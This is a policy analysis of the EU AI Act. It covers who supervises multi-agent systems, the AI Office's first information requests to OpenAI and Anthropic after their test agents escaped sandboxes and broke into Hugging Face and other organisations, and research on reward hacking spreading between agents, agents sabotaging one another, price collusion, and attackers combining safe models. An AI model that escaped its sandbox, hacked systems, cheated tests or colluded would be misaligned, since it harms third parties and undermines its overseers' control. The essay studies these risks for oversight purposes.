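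It is also unclear who supervises an agent that uses models from different labs, because Article 75 refers to "the model and the system" without addressing cases with two models. Suppose lab B's agent uses lab B's model for negotiation but sends contracts to another lab's model for checking. The AI Office could argue that it has exclusive competence because lab B developed one of the models, while a national authority could reply that the rule requires all the models to come from the same group.

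There are good reasons for the AI Office not to supervise every agent. Thousands of companies may build systems on other companies' models, and a few dozen extra officials in Brussels could not supervise them all. National regulators are also closer to hospitals and carriers, and may know more about how they work. But dividing supervision requires the authorities to cooperate, and the Act's main procedures for cooperation apply either to high-risk systems or to systems that the AI Office already supervises.

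The same division affects testing. The Omnibus lets the AI Office set up an EU-level regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which companies can develop and test AI under supervision, but only for the systems the Office supervises. Lab B could test its sales agent there, while the start-up would have to test its purchasing agent in a national sandbox, so neither sandbox alone would show how the two agents behave together. However, the amended Article 57 allows the AI Office and national authorities to support joint sandboxes, which could test both agents together before a hospital relies on them.

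## What have the AI Office's first enforcement steps shown?

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have given the AI Office its first difficult case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Euronews' *'Unprecedented': OpenAI model autonomously hacked another AI company* (2026) covered the breach on 22 July. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude agent had also got out of a test environment, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

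The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, days after the Hugging Face story broke. Even then, the AI Office planned to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its first tool of choice. The office had held such talks since 2025 and reserves its formal powers for cases where the talks are not enough.

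### Two rounds of requests

News reports date the first information requests to either late August or October. There were probably two rounds.

On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in an interview that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by "humans or AI". It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

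More than 30 companies separately received questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same figure for requests about safety, security and training together. Virkkunen's more detailed account suggests that many of these companies only had to answer the copyright questions.

The Commission did not name the recipients. It confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a report on the Ukrainian site kurs.com.ua, the Commission did not reveal whether the two companies were among the recipients.

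*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) made the two companies' names public on 14 October. Both had volunteered documents about the breaches, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On the same day, Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin about requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring, without naming any company. The August round covered the same topics, so she may have been describing that round. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that she had told the scientific panel five days earlier that the first requests went to providers around the world.

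The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also had a narrower purpose. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays the Bloomberg report, which dates the requests to October. Virkkunen did not mention these questions in August.

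OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among the providers that the Commission spared in August because it was already talking to them. No official has confirmed this, but it would explain why the AI Office was still relying on voluntary documents two months after its powers began.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Proceedings could eventually lead to fines, but opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

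Christoph predicted in May that the AI Office's first step would influence how seriously providers took it. Routine requests to everyone who had signed the Code of Practice would set a baseline, while waiting for an incident would look reactive. The office has done some of both, with a broad round in August that left out some providers and a round in October that responded to specific breaches.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast-moving events, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission was slow partly because the Act did not let it compel answers until August. However, more than two months then passed before news came that it had sent the two companies formal requests. It was still reading their replies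 four months after its powers began, which is enough time for companies to train and release new models.

### Does the Act apply to testing?

The answer depends mainly on three provisions:

- **Article 2(6)** excludes models and systems that someone developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development of models and systems "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.
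- **Article 55** requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models.

Article 2(6) probably gives OpenAI and Anthropic little protection, because a company that tests a model in the hope of selling it has not developed it solely for scientific research. The dispute is therefore mostly about Article 2(8).

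Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exclusion is decisive. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's definitions support this last point, because a company puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose, and an agent that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone or served that purpose.

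A Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said happened in the Hugging Face incident, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

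This comparison makes sense as policy but is weaker as law. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, not to every model that causes damage there. The Commission could argue that Article 2(8) exempts only testing, and that breaking into another company's systems is no longer testing. It would have more trouble calling the breach "testing in real-world conditions", because Article 3(57) defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather reliable data. Neither company has described its breach as such a test.

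Maarten Herbosch takes a position closer to the Commission's. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), he argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, which implies that the Act applied to it. But he also warns that future incidents may not be reportable, so his argument does not mean that the Act covers every escape from a laboratory.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, Euractiv reported, which would make it more awkward for the company to argue later that the Act did not apply. But a company can report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to. OpenAI filed no formal report, however, on another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.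 The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

The Commission's best option is probably to rely on Article 55. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not need to show that an escaped agent was on the market. It could instead examine whether a company that sells models with systemic risk in the EU had properly assessed and reduced the risks of developing them. Recital 114 supports this approach. Under it, providers should evaluate models before their first release and take measures throughout a model's lifecycle, so their duties can hardly be limited to what happens after release.

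Much then depends on what happened to the models under test:

| Status of the model | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market when the test took place | Article 2(8) should not apply, because the test did not come before release |
| Released in the EU after the test | The Commission can examine how the provider assessed the risks of development, but the provider can argue that the test itself remains exempt |
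| Never released | Scannell's argument is strongest, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research before release |

Even for a model that was never released, the Commission could use the breach as evidence of how the company handles its other models. It would need to link the breach to those models, for example by showing that the company uses the same safeguards when it develops models for sale. The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 fits less well because it protects the model and its infrastructure from attack, and here the outside organisations needed protection from the model.

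OpenAI disclosed its breach before the Commission's power to fine began, so it could also object that a fine would punish earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk management continued after that date, or if it asked for changes to current practice instead of imposing a fine.

Before any of this is settled, the Commission can request information relevant to the compliance of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in the EU. It would need a firmer position before imposing a fine, because the company could challenge the fine in the EU courts.

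The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that on 9 October Virkkunen described the existing rules as perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Her assessment seems too confident. The Commission may well have a workable case against these two companies, but it rests on duties tied to models they sell. A laboratory that had never released a model in the EU could cause the same damage without owing those duties.

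### Staff and money

In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to help it test and evaluate models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

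The safety unit's background in cybersecurity suits the present case, but its size is a concern. In September, according to Uuk's summary, the *New York Times* reported that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act and that the AI Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Christoph notes that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. The office's total of 140 includes staff with other jobs, so it can't be compared directly with that target. The safety unit would have to grow roughly fourfold to reach it. The gap may be somewhat smaller, since staff elsewhere in the office also work on the duties of model providers, such as copyright.

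The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 extra full-time staff for its new work on AI systems, so those posts would not ease the workload of the people who supervise models.

Outside contractors can fill some of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, and one of the six lots was for an interface to evaluate agents. This interface would help the AI Office see how a model behaves when it can use tools and act over many steps. To test how several companies' agents behave together, the office would also need access to those companies' systems, which a contract with an evaluator cannot provide.

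A small unit depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases became public because the companies disclosed them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, members of the scientific panel warned at a special meeting on 9 October that many incidents may go unreported. They also thought that leading labs were investing in increasingly powerful models despite inadequate security and safety practices, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives. If the panel is right, the AI Office will need to look for problems itself, which takes far more staff than reading companies' replies.

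### One company's agents and their victims

In both breaches, the company that trained the model was also testing the agent, and it has acknowledged what the agent did. This makes the breaches easier to investigate, because the AI Office knows whom to ask and nobody seriously disputes whose agents caused the harm. A decision could establish whether a provider is responsible under the Act when a model it is still testing harms an organisation that is not its customer.

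The breaches also fit the definition of systemic risk better than the antibiotic shortage does, because a model needs advanced capabilities to break into other companies' systems on its own. The Code of Practice includes both cyber offence and loss of control among its specified risks.

The present cases concern separate incidents at separate companies, and the Commission can decide each one without examining how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents would affect each other. Suppose instead that Hugging Face had defended itself with an agent built on another lab's model, and that this agent had responded to the attack by cutting off thousands of legitimate customers. To understand the full damage, the AI Office would have to combine OpenAI's explanation of the attack, the other lab's explanation of its model's drastic response and Hugging Face's records. It would then have to decide how much each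 company should have foreseen.

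## What evidence is there that harm arises between agents?

The antibiotic shortage and the defending agent that cuts off Hugging Face's customers are both hypothetical. Researchers have produced related failures in laboratories, some of them severe, but there is much less evidence of harm arising between different companies' agents in ordinary use.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a widely used classification of failures, based on what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition,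 for example when sellers' agents keep prices high at their customers' expense.

The antibiotic shortage counts as conflict in this broad sense, although none of the agents is hostile. The hospital, the wholesaler and the carrier would all have been better off if the first order had gone through.

Hammond and colleagues also ran a small driving experiment in which neither agent was faulty. They trained one model on the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule that they move left. Pairs of models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations after this training, compared with 2 of 40 without it. Each model had learned its own rule correctly and would have passed a test on it. But the researchers had built in the incompatibility, and the experiment does not show how often such clashes happen in practice.

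Agents can also fail together without affecting each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes conformity, where agents influence one another as they interact, from monoculture, where they make the same mistake because they run on the same or similar models. The distinction matters to a supervisor because a provider can look for a defect in its model by testing one copy and then fix it for every customer, whereas influence shows up only when agents can see or respond to each other.

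### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how agents influence one another, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

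Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

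Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. After three rounds, the share of cheaters reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because an agent that cheats can also influence its neighbours.

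Some of Vaid's other results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model and the instructions. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Telling agents in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even with no teammate's work to copy. Vaid acknowledges that the shared record may also have helped agents cheat by showing them a method that worked.

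Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but Google DeepMind researchers saw one arise on its own. They asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the software that checked the proofs, and fake solutions spread to the remaining problems within 27 minutes through a shared library, according to the technology site tbreak. Other agents audited the fakes, refused to continue and filed complaints without being asked. These complaints were an early warning, but nobody was monitoring the complaint box, as forum user skybrian points out in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*.

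### Sabotage and price-fixing

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on conflict and collusion. In one, the company told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, locked accounts and disguised their own code. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never resolved. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others.

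In another experiment, between three and eight agents with the same costs sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Evidence from a real market suggests that much simpler software can have a similar effect. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that these algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors. This poses a problem for the AI Act, which limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If ordinary pricing software can keep prices up, a model provider can argue that collusion between its agents is not such a risk.

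Anthropic's closest parallel to the hospital case is an experiment in which agents shared a computer system with limited capacity. They had no way to coordinate, so they flooded the system with requests, up to 30 times per second, to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Repeating a request was sensible for each agent, but together the agents made the system almost useless.

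### Many agents, the same mistake

Anthropic attributes such failures partly to how alike its agents are. In a software project, 18 of 30 agents running on one model independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. The company expects more variety in real use, where agents have different instructions and run on different models. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 80% of the market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI.

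Using models from several developers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had five coding agents write the same program using 23 models from several developers. They ran the 48 versions that passed an initial check on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, whereas independent mistakes would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

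Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents cannot remove a shared error. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios. For each model, they set aside the trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and studied the rest of its behaviour. When many agents trade, the variance of this remaining behaviour, averaged over all of them, is:

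variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for a single agent, ρ is the average correlation between two agents, and N is the number of agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so ten agents would have a variance of about 0.0111 and a hundred about 0.0101. If their errors were independent, the figures would be 0.0021 and 0.0002.

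More capable models had more strongly correlated behaviour, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Both findings are tentative. The study's seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. With so few models, the study could also easily have missed an effect of sharing a provider.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market. Prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent received the same false commentary claiming the asset was worth 25–30% less than it appeared, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. Because the researchers supplied the misinformation, the experiment shows what happens if agents share a bad source, but not how likely that is. It also shows that similarity is useful when the shared information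 is right, so a supervisor could do harm by forcing companies to use different models everywhere.

### Combining safe models on purpose

In an older experiment, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether an attacker could get more out of two models than out of either alone. One model was capable but refused harmful requests, and the other was willing but less capable. Because the attacker combined the models deliberately, the experiment is not evidence of spontaneous interaction, although it is often cited as such in policy debates. In the pairing with the largest gain, the attacker obtained working software with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts with both models, and in less than about 3% with either alone. The tasks were synthetic, and another AI model graded the results.

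A person designed the attacker's strategy, which divided the task and decided which model did what. The models did not seek each other out. Yet Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, write that agents deemed safe proved capable of cyberattacks "by sharing seemingly innocuous sub-tasks between them". This wording suggests that the agents organised the work themselves.

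The experiment does support the narrower claim that testing each model separately can miss what someone can do with several. Anderson describes a later example from outside the laboratory in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different copies of Claude. As in the experiment, people planned the attack.

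### The Flash Crash of 2010

The best-documented case of harm between automated systems predates today's AI agents. On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by about 9%, wiping out more than $1 trillion within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*.

According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. in an already nervous market. Its software aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, absorbed some of these sales at first, but then began to pass contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while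 buying only about 200 more than they sold, according to the regulators' report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Because the investor's software based its sales on trading volume, even this circular trading could make it sell faster.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price then stabilised, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its earlier level. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades in other securities had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

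Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of individual trading accounts and found that the fastest traders responded to price changes just as they had on the previous three days. As in the hospital case, programs behaving normally took part in an abnormal result. The causes are still debated. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers suggestive evidence that traders who normally connect different markets stopped doing so, which left the investor dependent on buyers in just one market.

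The comparison with AI agents is weak in several places. The investor's program followed a fixed rule, while an agent built on a language model can ask what is going on, negotiate or change its plan. That might stop a spiral early, as the truces in Anthropic's experiment suggest, or start one that nobody expected. The futures also traded on a single exchange, which could pause everyone at once and had a record of every trade. Even so, the regulators took almost five months to publish their full findings, according to the CFTC's page for its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The hospital's supply chain has no common record and no way to pause everyone at once. A disruption there could also do lasting harm to a patient who needed an antibiotic that morning, whereas share prices can recover in half an hour.

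### Are these really failures between agents?

A sceptic can argue that most of these failures come from individual agents that happen to be working alongside others. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board, and METR (2026) describes how agents typically found it and joined the attack. But Anderson notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. He also cites research in which the spread of harmful ideas between agents was easy to prevent, at least for now.

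Better models might therefore solve much of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal with competing or hostile agents, so some of the failures may come from a gap in training that each provider could close. The honest behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5 and the truces between copies of Mythos 5 also suggest that better models could help.

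This argument is persuasive about the spread of misconduct, though good behaviour in one experiment may not carry over to another. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The argument is much less persuasive about clashes and feedback loops, because the driving models followed their rules and the fastest traders in 2010 behaved as usual. Making each agent better at its own task would not have removed either problem, and if Ross and colleagues are right, it could make agents' errors more alike.

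The experiments also did not mix models from different developers, which is the situation that matters most for an agent ecosystem. Anthropic used copies of its own models, and each of Ross and colleagues' simulated markets had only one model family. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) cautions that its delegation test, in which a single model makes the decisions for a workflow with several roles, is not evidence about how different models interact. Real deployments provide little evidence either, since Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected their agents by design in mid-2026. The shortage of documented accidents between companies' agents is therefore weak evidence that such connections are safe. A more informative test would give agents from several developers separate owners, competing instructions and one shared tool, as in the hospital's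 supply chain.

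## Does the Act cover agents built from several providers' models and tools?

Whether the Act requires any company to run such a test depends on how the law classifies an agent and which company counts as its provider.

### An agent is a system with a model inside

The European Commission sees no need for a separate legal category for agents, because it thinks the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them. In April 2026, Virkkunen took the similar view that agents mainly have elements of general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). Article 3(66) defines such a system as one that runs on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes.

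The text of the Act supports treating agents as AI systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find that an agent meets every element of this definition. An agent that cancels an order fits the element about influencing environments better than a chatbot that only writes text. Nannini and colleagues also think the legislators left "agent" undefined on purpose, because they wanted to regulate AI systems rather than particular ways of building them.

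When an agent runs on another company's model, the Act regulates both the model and the system built on it. Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that both sets of duties apply. If a start-up builds a purchasing agent on Lab A's model, Lab A has the duties for the model and the start-up has those for the agent. The Act doesn't settle where the model ends and the system begins. Hacker and Holweg would count a component that looks up documents for the model as part of the system. By the same logic, most of what distinguishes an agent from a model, such as its tools, memory and harness, belongs to the system.

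Few of the Act's duties apply to an agent just because it is an AI system. The bans, including the one on harmful manipulation, and the transparency rules do apply. According to Nugteren, draft guidelines from May 2026 count an exchange of actions as interaction, and would require an agent to disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to deal with a person. The purchasing agent would have to tell a human salesperson that it is artificial, but would not have to tell the wholesaler's agent. The demanding duties, such as risk management and monitoring after sale, apply only to high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest.

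### When linked agents count as one system

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Companies could comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but there was no sign of it in early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

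Under the draft, several AI systems count as one if they are part of a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The European Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules. It expressly applies the principle to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Suppose a company sells a recruitment product in which one agent summarises applications, another scores them and a third drafts the replies. Recruitment is a high-risk use. The company might argue that the first agent performs only a narrow procedural task, which Article 6(3) can exempt. Under the draft, that agent could stay exempt only if its function was genuinely separable and its summaries did not feed into the decision. The company also could not avoid the high-risk category by requiring a person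 to approve each result.

Under the draft, if a provider markets an agent for general use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended and the agent as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the provider's own examples showed the agent screening job applicants. A general assistant could therefore face heavier duties than the start-up's specialised purchasing agent.

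The rule on linked systems would not group the hospital's agent with the wholesaler's and the carrier's. The Act ties classification to the intended purpose specified by a provider, and no provider has specified one for the three agents together. The hospital's agent tries to buy cheaply, while the wholesaler's tries to sell at a good price. Nugteren likewise argues that the draft covers arrangements that serve a single high-risk purpose, but not the collective risks of agents under separate control.

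### Is buying medicines a high-risk use?

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and the list is exhaustive. Two of the areas come close to the hospital case, but neither includes buying medicines.

Point 2 covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The draft guidelines limit the road traffic category to road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, so the carrier does not qualify just because its lorries use the roads. The guidelines also require a safety component to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and to be for use by an organisation that a member state has identified as critical. The July 2026 amendments make it harder still to include a purchasing agent, because a recital excludes systems that serve only purposes such as automation, service efficiency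 or performance optimisation.

Point 5 includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A public hospital may count as a public authority. If it used a separate system to decide which patients received the last antibiotics, that system might well be high-risk, and so subject to the Act's strictest product rules. The draft gives a similar example, in which a local authority uses AI to allocate scarce hours of home care. The hospital's purchasing agent helped cause the shortage, but those rules would not apply to it because it does not assess patients.

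A system can also be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Software that compares prices and places orders has no medical purpose, so this rule does not make it high-risk either. In their survey of common uses, Nannini and colleagues similarly classify an accounting agent that checks invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it evaluates creditworthiness.

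The start-up, lab B and the provider of the carrier's agent would therefore have none of the high-risk duties for these agents, even after December 2027. However, the Commission can add uses to Annex III, and their duties might change if it added the supply of medicines.

### When a change makes a company the provider

The carrier's agent runs on a modified open-weight model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a customer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on selected data) may become the provider of the new version. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

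The threshold for modifying a model, a third of the computation used to train the original, is high. Training a model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is 3.6 × 10^24. A company would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Adapting the model to logistics with a billion tokens of shipping records would take about 7.2 × 10^20 operations, or 0.02% of the threshold. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

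The original developer would therefore remain the provider of the carrier's model, even if it had never seen the shipping records. This spares small companies from documenting a model they barely changed. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a modification matters, because a short round of training can change how a model responds to a failed delivery. If the carrier's agent is not high-risk, the company that did the training has no duty under the Act to assess that change.

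Under Article 25(1), a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that used a general assistant to decide who was eligible for care could become a provider this way. Under Article 25(2), the assistant's original provider would have to cooperate with the hospital, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

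Agents make it harder to say what a substantial modification is. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the start-up assessed its agent with one pricing tool and the hospital connected another, the hospital might become the provider. If the start-up had designed and assessed the agent to work with new tools, the hospital probably would not. Nugteren adds that the definition is written for distinct events, while an agent with a memory may change a little with every task. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

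### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the Act's main attempt to connect the provider of a high-risk system with its suppliers. It requires them to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The version reproduced by Mishcon de Reya covers suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amended text from the European Commission adds suppliers of AI models. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend the duty to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

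The duty works only if the companies know about each other. Schnurr points out that an agent may not connect to an outside service until it is running, so the service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The open-source exemption would rarely help, because a web service can be free to use without having an open-source licence.

Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. Those suppliers would collect the information they need from their own suppliers. He would also let a supplier refuse high-risk uses in its terms, as long as its own conduct didn't contradict the refusal. His paper is part of a series by the think tank CERRE. The series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might benefit from a narrower duty.

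Schnurr's proposal is practical, since a start-up cannot sign a contract with a company it cannot identify, but it is less secure as a reading of the law. Article 25(4) covers tools and services that are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, and "used" would naturally include a tool that an agent calls while running. Schnurr relies partly on Recital 88, which refers to parts that the provider has incorporated, but a recital cannot narrow the wording of an article. His reading would also exclude the tools that an agent finds for itself, which its provider knows least about.

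The start-up chose the pricing tool, so on either reading it would need an agreement with the tool's owner if its agent were high-risk and it had a contract for that use. Lab B and the provider of the carrier's agent might each need one too. The owner could then know that all three agents depended on its prices, but Article 25(4) would require it only to help each customer comply. It would not have to consider what happened when all three agents reacted to a price change at once.

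Article 25(4) would not connect the start-up with lab B either. Their agents do business with each other, but neither company supplies a part of the other's product. Information can pass down a supply chain under the article, but the hospital's problem arose between a buyer and a seller.

### What would providers have to foresee?

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must consider the system's intended use and its foreseeable misuse, which under Article 3(13) can result from interaction with other AI systems. But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information.

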